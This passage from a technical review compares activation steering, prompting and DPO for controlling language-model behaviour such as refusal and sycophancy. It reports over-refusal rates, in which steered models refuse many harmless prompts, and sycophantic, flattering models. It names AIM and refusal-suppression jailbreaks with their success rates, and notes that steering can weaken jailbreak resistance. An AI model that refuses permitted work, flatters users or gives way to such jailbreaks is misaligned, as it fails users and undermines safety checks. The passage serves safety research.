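O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested open-ended answers too. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. The researchers clamped some of these features at a strength of 12 and counted refusals on 250 other prompts. Five features affected refusal, and they chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

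| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Success of multi-turn jailbreaks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Resistance to misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
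| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

A single feature, found from one prompt, made the model refuse many kinds of harmful request, including ones spread over several turns. But at a steering strength of 12, refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose by 38 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 62. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

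The lower test scores are harder to explain. The steered model gave wrong answers rather than refusing the questions, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Information lost by the SAE doesn't explain the drop either, because the researchers added back the part of each activation that the SAE could not reconstruct.

To test whether the refusal feature itself was lowering test scores, the researchers steered with a feature for Western philosophy. Scores fell too, in some cases further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal steering raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. The researchers note that their SAE was small and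 that a larger one might contain more precise features.

### Entangled safety behaviours

Steering that harms safety behaviours other than its target often leaves general ability intact. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three open models of up to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, make up fewer facts or show less bias. They used five methods, all with vectors derived from contrasted examples, and measured the effects on 17 datasets (18 in the 2026 version). The datasets covered harmful answers, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

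The researchers summarise the off-target effects in a number they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ is the score on dataset i without steering, y′ᵢ is the score with steering, and n is the number of datasets that do not measure the target. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. If steering changes four scores by 5 points each, entanglement is 5, but if it changes one by 20 and leaves the other three unchanged, entanglement is 10. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as an equal loss. The company should use the number to spot problems and then look at the individual scores.

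Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. One social score fell by as much as 76%. Steering models to comply with harmful requests consistently made them more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Siu and colleagues did not steer sycophancy, so they did not show how reducing it would affect refusals.

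Other effects differed between models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering two models to comply with harmful requests made them less likely to distort an opinion when rewriting it. The company therefore can't rely on tests of someone else's model, even if it uses the same method and target.

The researchers also divided the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. For removing refusals, the two best methods scored between 4.5 and 9.4. For reducing hallucination, the best result for any method and model was 1.71, and several ratios were negative. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse. A high ratio can be misleading, because a method that has little effect on any behaviour can still score well. One such method scored above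 7 for bias in two models.

Two precautions helped. The first was to discard candidate directions that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary prompts, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The second was conditional steering, which acts only on certain prompts. It usually kept the intended effect with less entanglement than unfiltered steering, but in one hallucination experiment it left Llama more willing to answer harmful requests. It also worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones. Approval-seeking prompts look ordinary too, so the company may run into the same difficulty.

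The filter may partly explain why reasoning survived here but not in Phi-3 Mini, where the researchers held a feature at a high value on every token. The two studies also used different models, layers and kinds of vector, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### Three kinds of specificity

Steering can weaken a model's defences against jailbreaks even when its target seems unrelated to them. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, discussed below, tests this for a target close to refusal, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports it for a range of targets. In the second paper, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour being steered. The paper attributes these changes to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that control refusal.

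Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, distinguish three requirements for steering. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour that ought to stay the same. Robust specificity means that it still preserves that related behaviour when the prompts change. Of the 12 earlier steering studies they reviewed, most checked general specificity, two checked control specificity and none checked robust specificity.

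They applied these tests to steering against over-refusal. The related behaviour to preserve was refusal of harmful requests, and the changed prompts were jailbreaks. They used five methods to build vectors from 256 training examples, which included harmful requests with refusals to show the behaviour to keep. They chose each steering strength using a score that rewarded answering harmless prompts and penalised answering harmful ones. For the jailbreak test, they put each of 25 jailbreaks in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 2,500 prompts. The table shows the results for the difference-of-means method before and after steering.

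| Model | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Safe answers to the same prompts with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

This method did not significantly change MMLU scores, GSM8K scores or fluency in any of the four models. A developer who tested only the model's abilities and its responses to plain harmful requests would have approved the vector for Llama 3.1 8B, although it halved the share of safe answers under jailbreaks.

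Goyal and Daumé explain the pattern by the positions of the activations. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, which moves its activation towards those of harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses whenever a reading for harm exceeds 5, and that the reading is 9 for a plain harmful request, 6 for the same request with a jailbreak, and 5.5 for a harmless question about a prop knife. Subtracting 2 from every reading gives 7, 4 and 3.5. The model still refuses the plain harmful request and now answers the question about the prop knife, but it also complies with the jailbroken request.

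One of the five methods tries to avoid this by removing the overlap with genuine refusal. If v is the direction for mistaken refusals and u is a unit vector for justified ones, it uses

v′ = v − (v · u)u

which is at right angles to u. It then removes v′ from the activations. This reduced the damage under jailbreaks in all four models compared with the difference of means, but the share of safe answers still fell by between 9 and 25 percentage points. A right angle to u protects only what u captures, and the researchers had built u from plain harmful requests.

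Adding jailbreaks to the training examples might help, though perhaps not against new ones. For the company, the equivalent of a jailbreak is a user who presses for agreement in a way its examples did not include, such as by claiming to be an expert or repeating a wrong objection five times. The company should also test actual jailbreaks, in case its sycophancy vector overlaps with refusal.

### A broader comparison

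SteerScope, a test suite from October 2026, combines most of these checks. *Does Steering Break Your Model* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and two forms of fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One of the 15 measures scores how clearly an answer expresses the intended concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, following instructions, jailbreaks, over-refusal, bias and truthfulness. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to new languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

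For most methods, the researchers used 500 concepts, with 72 pairs of answers for each. They ran the more resource-intensive tests on 50 of the concepts. They varied each method's strength and plotted the intended effect against the average of the eleven side effects.

Stronger intended effects generally came with more side effects. One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts the steering strength for each token. At its selected setting, it raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average. Methods that train a vector usually had a better balance of intended effects and side effects than methods that compute one directly, such as the difference of means.

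This ranking depends on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. A company that cared mostly about jailbreaks might rank the methods differently. Individual steering methods also beat prompting on some abilities.

Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. To test whether any small disturbance would do this, the researchers reversed the steering direction, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses. This suggests that the side effects depended on the steering direction and were not just the result of disturbing the model.

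The team then tested vectors made from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives some results for the smaller model, each relative to the unsteered model in the same language. Relevance and fluency are also scored from 0 to 2, and a higher number in those columns means a greater loss.

| Method | Concept gain: English, other languages | Relevance lost: English, other languages | Fluency lost: English, other languages |
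|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| Difference of means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The intended effect was about as strong in the new languages, but the answers were usually less relevant to the question. Among the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, relevance fell further in the new languages for 11, and fluency fell further for 9. If the company tested an English vector in Korean only for flattery, it could miss these side effects and conclude that the vector worked perfectly well.

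Like most of the tests so far, the suite tests adding a concept, not removing one. For the language comparison, Yang and colleagues also used the same English prompts to choose each method's setting and to score it, and they acknowledge that the scores may be somewhat optimistic as a result. The company can still use the design, replacing the concept score with its own sycophancy tests.

### A geometric account of the damage

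These studies find side effects by running tests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, published in May 2026, try to predict them from the change in the activation. Let h be the original activation, x the steered one, and f the direction of some feature that should stay the same. Steering changes the reading of that feature by f · (x − h). The researchers define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all such features:

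E[ (f · (x − h))² ] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), with Σ = E[ f fᵀ ]

Moving an activation the same distance in two different directions can do very different amounts of damage, because features in a real model cluster in some directions and are sparse in others. If features were spread evenly across all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix. The damage would then depend only on how far the activation moved, and the shortest move would be the safest.

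Because nobody has a complete list of a model's features, the researchers replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations from a sample of ordinary text. This puts a larger penalty on changes along directions that the model uses heavily. Their correction, COAST, fixes the activation's length and its alignment with the target direction. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST searches among them for the one that does the least damage.

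A small example shows what the search can gain. Take an activation h = (0, 1, 0), and suppose that the first coordinate stands for frankness and the third for coldness. The company wants to raise frankness to 0.6 while keeping the length at 1. Rotating h straight towards frankness gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose also that frankness and coldness tend to occur together, with

Σ = [ 1, 0, 0.5 ; 0, 1, 0 ; 0.5, 0, 1 ]

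where semicolons separate the rows. The damage from the straight rotation is 0.40. The best choice is about (0.6, 0.77, −0.23), which is equally frank but slightly less cold, and its damage is 0.33. Moving a little way against coldness offsets part of the change in features that combine the two.

In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six tests fell as the predicted damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers varied the steering strength, and stronger steering tends to both raise the predicted damage and lower accuracy. A harder test would compare different steering interventions of the same strength.

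Across four models, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition when both methods steered equally well, and it slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed. Straight rotation also does this, without using Σ, and its average accuracy was within about 0.3 percentage points of COAST's in every model. COAST steered more successfully than straight rotation in three of the four models, by at most 2.1 points, and less successfully in the other.

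The choice of Σ can also cause the method to miss safety problems. Requests that call for a refusal are rare in ordinary text, so a direction that matters only for them would have little weight. The company could add such requests to the sample or give particular features more weight, which the method allows. It would still have to test refusals directly, because predicted damage is an average over many features and can be low even if refusals get worse.

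### Side effects of preference training

Preference training also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that RLHF can make models more sycophantic, strengthen political biases and reduce truthfulness. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's protections against toxic and unfair answers. The smaller Gemma model also lost mathematical ability after full SimPO training, and Olmo 3 became more compliant with harmful requests. The company should therefore run the same tests whichever method it chooses, including those for over-refusal and lost ability.

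A side effect is easier to trace to steering than to training. If refusals fall when the company steers the model, it can lower the steering strength in steps, without changing the weights, and see whether refusals rise again. After a training run, it can compare the new model with the old one, but any difference could come from anything in the training data or from random variation between runs. To find out whether the preference comparisons about flattery caused the change, the company would have to retrain without them, preferably more than once.

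## Choosing between steering, prompting and preference training

With its side-effect tests in place, the company can compare several ways of making its assistant less flattering. It could steer the model with its sycophancy vector, run DPO on the comparisons it has collected, or tell the assistant in the system prompt to name the faults in a plan before praising it. Papers on steering mostly compare one steering method with another, so researchers have rarely tested these options on the same models and data.

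### DPO and three kinds of steering on the same pairs

Guan, Chen and Pan made such a comparison in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (September 2026). They tried to make three open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B) refuse jailbreaks. The models already refused most plainly harmful requests. All four methods used the same 5,406 training pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer.

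For DPO, the researchers used the safe answer as the preferred one, trained LoRA matrices and merged them into the weights. For contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference-of-means method, they used the activations at the last token of each answer. For probe-based steering, they trained a linear classifier on the same activations and steered along the classifier's direction. The remaining method, flow-based steering, replaces the vector with a small neural network.

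This network, u, takes the current activation and returns a velocity, so the push can differ from one token to the next. The activation moves according to

dh/dt = u(h, t)

for a fixed time T. A program approximates this path with n short moves, called Euler steps:

h ← h + (T/n) · u(h, t)

Guan and colleagues used three steps and T = 0.7. The standard way to train the network u is to take an unsafe activation h₀ and a safe activation h₁, pick a point (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁ on the line between them, and train u to output h₁ − h₀ at that point. Where many of these lines pass close together, u learns their average direction.

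Suppose training produced u(h) = m − h, where m is the centre of the safe activations. Each step would cover 0.7/3, or about 23%, of the remaining distance. After three steps, an activation that started two units from m would be about 0.9 units away, and one already at m would not move. A fixed vector would move both by the same amount. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which developed the method that Guan and colleagues adapted, found that the learned paths were curved and varied considerably between tokens.

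The researchers tested the models on about 310 harmful requests with two jailbreaks. AIM instructs the model to answer as an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids the usual refusal phrases. Another language model judged whether each answer gave usable help, and its judgments matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless instructions and repeated the tests, without rerunning DPO or recomputing the steering interventions. The table gives averages over the three models, with post-fine-tuning figures to the right of each arrow.

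| Method | AIM attacks that succeeded | Refusal-suppression attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% | 65.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% | 65.3% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% | 66.3% |
| Probe-based | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% | 65.7% |
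| Flow-based | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% | 61.6% |

Before fine-tuning, DPO stopped nearly all the attacks. Flow steering stopped about a quarter of the AIM attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the other two methods had almost no effect.

Harmless fine-tuning raised the rate for the DPO models from 2.7% to 43.6%, but it also raised the rate for the untreated models from 41.1% to 73.5%. DPO's advantage over the untreated models shrank from 38 percentage points to 30, while flow steering's grew from 10 to 13. Much of the new vulnerability therefore came from fine-tuning weakening all of these models, and DPO still gave more than twice as much protection as flow steering.

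These averages combine models with very different results. In Llama, the success rate of AIM attacks after DPO and fine-tuning was 2.9%. In Qwen 14B, fine-tuning raised it from 6.7% to 86.9% with DPO and from 11.8% to 92.7% with flow steering, so neither method left much protection. Results also varied by layer. Before fine-tuning, AIM attacks on Llama succeeded less often with flow steering at layer 8 than at layer 16 (7.7% against 15.3%), but fine-tuning reversed the order, with 71.2% at layer 8 and 9.9% at layer 16. A developer therefore can't tell from tests run before an update which setting will still protect the model afterward.

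CAA may have failed partly because the steering was too weak. The researchers added a vector of length 1 at layer 28 of Llama, where a typical activation has a length of about 28, so they changed it by less than 4%. But stronger steering did not help. In a separate sweep, steering layer 16 of Llama at a strength of 4 raised attack success from 39% to 62%, even though the vector pointed from unsafe answers towards safe ones. One plausible reason is that this vector came from the ends of answers, whereas conditional steering succeeded with a refusal vector from their openings. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this vector than against using contrasted examples in general.

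Most of the side effects occurred in the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B. Its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 47.6% to 69.2% with DPO and 63.2% with flow steering, and flow steering lowered its MMLU score from 57.6% to 43.2%. In the two larger models, flow steering did not lower MMLU, and refusals of harmless prompts changed by at most four points with either method. Flow steering also seems to protect abilities during later fine-tuning, but that finding needs checking because the steered Qwen 1.5B has exactly the same scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test before and after the update, while the untreated model's GSM8K score fell by 20 points.

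Guan and colleagues did not test SAE features, RLHF with a reward model, or models near the current frontier. Their attacks were fixed in advance, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the defence. Some figures come from a single training run.

### How many pairs, and how clean

DPO's lead depends on having enough data. Guan and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen 1.5B with different numbers of pairs from the original dataset, which has 63,094, and from a filtered version that keeps only pairs with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe answer. The table shows the share of refusal-suppression attacks that succeeded. For the untreated model, it was 34.9%.

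| Pairs | DPO, original | DPO, filtered | Flow, original | Flow, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 33.5% | 35.4% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% | 30.1% | 26.9% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – | 35.3% | – |

Filtering helped both methods. DPO did about as well with 2,000 filtered pairs as with 40,000 original ones (12.8% and 12.2%). Flow steering got most of its benefit from the first 200 filtered pairs. CAA and probe-based steering stayed close to 35% regardless of the amount of data.

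With filtered data, flow steering was ahead up to 500 pairs and DPO was ahead from 1,000. Part of flow steering's lead on small datasets may come from the training schedules. DPO made two passes through the data in batches of 256 pairs, so with 100 or 200 pairs it updated the weights only about twice. Flow steering made ten passes in batches of four to eight, which with 200 pairs allows several hundred updates. The researchers acknowledge that they kept each recipe fixed and did not equalise the computation. A developer with 200 pairs could train with DPO for longer, but this experiment did not test how well that would work.

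Whichever method the company picks, a few hundred pairs in which one answer clearly flatters and the other clearly doesn't are probably more useful than thousands in which the judges merely preferred one answer.

### From one kind of harm to another

The company's comparisons may also cover only some of the situations in which its assistant flatters people. Guan and colleagues tested a similar problem by training on one kind of harm and measuring another, with up to 1,500 pairs for each. In Llama, DPO trained only on toxic language reduced successful attacks on a general set of harmful requests from 37.3% to 9.3%. Flow steering trained on the same pairs reduced them only to 32.9%, and CAA and probe-based steering barely transferred.

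Qwen 14B showed no clear difference between DPO and flow steering. When both methods were trained on toxic language, attacks on the general set succeeded 32.0% of the time with DPO and 27.1% with flow steering, compared with 38.7% for the untreated model. Flow steering's results varied more between repeated runs than DPO's, so the five-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Training on general data sometimes worked better than training on a specialised dataset, even for the specialised subject. When the researchers trained Llama with DPO on cybercrime, 42.3% of cybercrime attacks still succeeded, compared with 24.9% after training on general harms. They had only 787 pairs on cybercrime, which may explain some of the difference. If the company has many examples of flattered business plans and few of flattered medical theories, it should probably train on all of them together.

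### Blocking what training missed

After the harmless fine-tuning, the two jailbreaks succeeded against the DPO-trained Qwen 14B 50.0% of the time on average. Guan and colleagues reduced this to 4.2% without retraining the model. They used a probe to score each token for harmfulness, and replaced the finished answer with a refusal if the average score over any window of 16 tokens passed a threshold. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

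This uses the model's activations without steering it. Strengthening flow steering in response to an alarm instead gave inconsistent results, and at some thresholds more attacks succeeded. Text-only monitors also worked as triggers. In a test on Qwen 1.5B, the probe and the text monitor Qwen3Guard each cut the success rate of AIM attacks from 18.5% to 2.2%.

The main attraction of a probe is that it needs several hundred thousand times less computation than Qwen3Guard if it reads activations the model has already computed. The blocking experiments did not get this saving, because the researchers passed each answer through a separate 32-billion-parameter model to obtain the activations. Replacing a flattering answer with a refusal would make no sense, but the company could use another variant from the study, which asks the model to rewrite a flagged answer. In Qwen 14B, rewriting was as effective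 as blocking, though its effectiveness depended more on the model.

### Prompting against steering on 500 concepts

None of these experiments included a system prompt, which is the company's cheapest option, but AxBench did. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of published SAE features and compared ways of getting Gemma 2 models to include each concept in their answers. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The methods that required training data used up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

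The researchers then tested each method on ten ordinary instructions per concept, using five to choose the steering strength and five to calculate the score. The score runs from 0 to 2 and, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, combines grades for how well the response expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The average scores over two layers in each model were 0.894 for prompting, 0.615 for LoRA fine-tuning, 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.165 for SAE features. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It learns a single direction that is used both to detect the concept and to produce it.

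Every concept was the label of an existing SAE feature, which may have hurt the SAEs rather than helped them. If a label misdescribed its feature, the SAE would fail, but the other methods could still succeed because they learned from examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues also note that the automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

They tried to correct for bad labels by using the training examples to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. This is the strongest evidence so far that how well a feature detects a concept is a poor predictor of how well it can produce that concept.

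### Steering that imitates a prompt

Since AxBench appeared, several steering methods have caught up with prompting. The table shows scores at layer 20 of each model, collected by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) in *Steer Like the LLM*.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS, steering vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
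| RePS, LoRA | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), can train either a steering vector or LoRA matrices on preference pairs. This makes it possible to compare the two with the same preference objective, varying only where the model is changed. LoRA scored higher in the smaller model, and the vector scored higher in the larger one. However, LoRA's score fell as the model grew, which suggests that its settings did not suit the larger model, so the vector's higher score there is weak evidence for steering.

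RePS is also one of the few methods tested for removing a concept, which is closer to what the company needs. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that RePS interventions withstood prompts that overcame a written instruction to avoid the concept. A user who tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and be supportive is trying something similar.

Heyman and Vandeputte began by measuring what a steering prompt does inside the model. They fed a model the same answer with and without the instruction in its prompt and subtracted the activations. When the instruction asked for sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was largest at the boundaries of sentences and at points where the answer could turn either flattering or frank. A constant vector does not follow this pattern, so the researchers let the strength depend on the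 activation:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · z, with λ(h) = max(w · h + b, 0)

Training fits the steering vector z and the numbers w and b so that the steered activations match those the prompt produced. It uses only answers where the prompt worked. A-PSR, which has the best scores in the table, does this at every layer.

The researchers also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making up facts. They compared trait scores out of 100 at the same coherence that prompting achieved. In Qwen2.5-7B, A-PSR scored 83.9, prompting 71.6 and the difference of means 34.8. In the two Llama models, A-PSR and prompting scored about the same, and both scored far higher than the difference of means. All these tests added a bad trait, so they show only indirectly how well the method would reduce one.

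*Beyond Steering Vector* reports AxBench scores of 1.015 and 1.113 for its flow method and describes it as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce the intervention, had already scored slightly above prompting in both models, so whether the flow method was first depends on how large a lead should count. A-PSR also beat prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant, the same trade-off as in SteerScope.

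### Adding steering to a prompt or a trained model

The company can use more than one method. Heyman and Vandeputte combined prompts with a version of PSR that steers a single layer. They used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows format instructions that a program can check, such as including two sections. The last column gives coherence out of 100, with a prompt alone and with both methods.

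| Model | Prompt alone | Steering alone | Both | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 → 94.6 |

Prompting alone was clearly better than steering alone in three of the four models, partly because a single steering direction cannot specify how many sections to write. Combining the two worked better than either method alone in all four models, though Mistral's answers became less coherent.

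Cui and Chen (2025) found in *Painless Activation Steering* that steering improved results even when the prompt already contained examples or the model had already been fine-tuned. Their method collects the training questions that the model answered wrongly, pairs each with the correct answer and with the model's answer, and uses the difference between the average activations for the two sets of pairs as the steering vector. They tested this method and two variants on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

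On TruthfulQA and a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the best steering variants raised accuracy by about 35% on average. Steering still added 16% to 18% when the prompt already contained ten corrected mistakes. It did not reliably improve results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which fits the view that steering adjusts dispositions more easily than abilities.

Their evidence on fine-tuning is thinner. On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B by 9% and steering raised it by 22%. Steering also improved the fine-tuned model, but it then did no better than the steered original. The researchers used other developers' published fine-tuned version and did not match its data to their own. A well-designed training run might have done much better, as DPO did in the September comparison.

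Among the 18 tasks, sycophancy had the vectors with the worst side effects, which lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points across the models and variants. An automatic search had chosen strengths as high as 32 because it compared them only on sycophancy scores. With strengths limited to 5 or less, the average loss for sycophancy and TruthfulQA fell to 9%. Cui and Chen recommend a strength of about 1 and suggest switching the vector off when the model is doing other tasks. The company can hardly switch it off this way, because its users ask for facts and opinions in the same conversation.

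### Choosing for the flattering assistant

The table sets out the trade-offs. "Measured" means at least one experiment supports the entry, often only in small models, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the method works or from someone's estimate.

| | Prompting | Steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A written instruction (argued) | A few hundred clean pairs gave flow steering most of its benefit (measured) | Still improving between 2,000 and 5,406 clean pairs (measured) |
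| Cost to build | Very low (argued) | About 100 seconds for a simple vector, including the search for layer and strength (measured) | Hours or days for reinforcement learning (argued, by Cui and Chen) |
| Cost to run | Extra tokens in every conversation (argued) | One addition per token for a fixed vector, more for a flow (argued) | None once the change is in the weights (argued) |
| Reversibility | Delete the instruction (argued) | Set the strength to zero (argued) | Restore old weights and lose later training (argued) |
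| Adjustability | Only through wording (argued) | Continuous, but with a narrow useful range (measured) | A new training run for each setting (argued) |
| Breadth of effect | Many concepts and most formats (measured) | Good for dispositions, poor for knowledge and reasoning (measured) | Transferred best between kinds of harm overall (measured) |
| Persistence after updates | The text carries over, but its effect may not (argued) | AIM attacks rose from 30.8% to 60.2% with flow steering (measured) | AIM attacks rose from 2.7% to 43.6% with DPO (measured) |
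| Inspectability | Anyone can read the instruction (argued) | SAE features have labels, which often fail to predict effects (measured) | People can read the comparisons but not the changed weights (argued) |

Preference training takes more work than steering, but the gap is smaller for the more effective kinds of steering. Flow steering and A-PSR also need training, and FSRL, which trains an adapter on preference pairs, takes about as much work as DPO, far more than a vector that can be built in a hundred seconds. Simple steering has a clearer advantage in storage. Cui and Chen put a vector for a model with 7 billion parameters at under 10 kilobytes and a compact fine-tuning adapter at around 50 megabytes, so a company could keep hundreds of vectors and load whichever it needed.

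The company should first try to fix its flattering assistant with the system prompt. If the prompt works on the easy cases, the company can also use the resulting answers to train a PSR intervention. The tests should include conversations in which users argue with the assistant for several turns, because a long conversation may weaken an instruction given at the start.

If too much flattery remains, the next step depends on how many clean preference pairs the company has. With a few hundred, it could add steering at a low strength and measure both flattery and MMLU scores. With several thousand, DPO is probably the better choice, since it was far more effective in the matched comparison and generalized better to subjects outside its training data. The number of pairs at which DPO overtakes steering may be quite different for flattery, because the estimate of 500 to 1,000 comes from refusals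 in one small model.

The company should also repeat its sycophancy tests after every fine-tuning run, even if the new data has nothing to do with flattery. If flattery has returned, the company can recompute a simple vector within minutes. To protect a DPO-trained model, it could mix some of the original comparisons into the new training data, although Guan and colleagues did not test that precaution.

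## Controlling several traits at once

The company wants its assistant to be less sycophantic, but also to stay warm, keep agreeing with users who are right, and answer briefly. If each of these traits had its own vector, the company could set the assistant's character by adjusting the strength of each vector. This works only if each vector changes its own trait without affecting the others, even when several are used at once.

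### How overlapping vectors add up

Suppose a model adds several unit vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, at strengths α₁, α₂ and so on. The projection of the activation onto vᵢ then changes by

Δsᵢ = αᵢ + Σ αⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other vector j

If every pair among twenty unit vectors has a cosine of 0.1, adding each vector at strength 1 moves the activation's projection onto each one by 2.9 instead of 1. The other nineteen vectors contribute the extra 19 × 0.1 = 1.9. The combined push has a length of √(20 + 380 × 0.1), about 7.6, compared with √20, about 4.5, for vectors at right angles. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 7.6 is about half the typical length of an activation, the same strength that worked best for a single vector in the Eiffel Tower experiment.

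The company can correct for overlaps that it has measured. Suppose two vectors have a cosine of 0.3, and it wants to move the first projection by 1 and the second by 0. It has to solve

α₁ + 0.3α₂ = 1
0.3α₁ + α₂ = 0

which gives α₁ ≈ 1.10 and α₂ ≈ −0.33. The push is only about 5% longer than a single unit vector. Larger overlaps cost much more. At a cosine of 0.87, the strengths become 4.11 and −3.58, and the push is twice as long as a unit vector. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a cosine that high between vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems.

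### Less sycophancy and less warmth

In a test of almost exactly what the company needs, the same researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat with one vector to reduce sycophancy and another to increase warmth. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means more of the trait.

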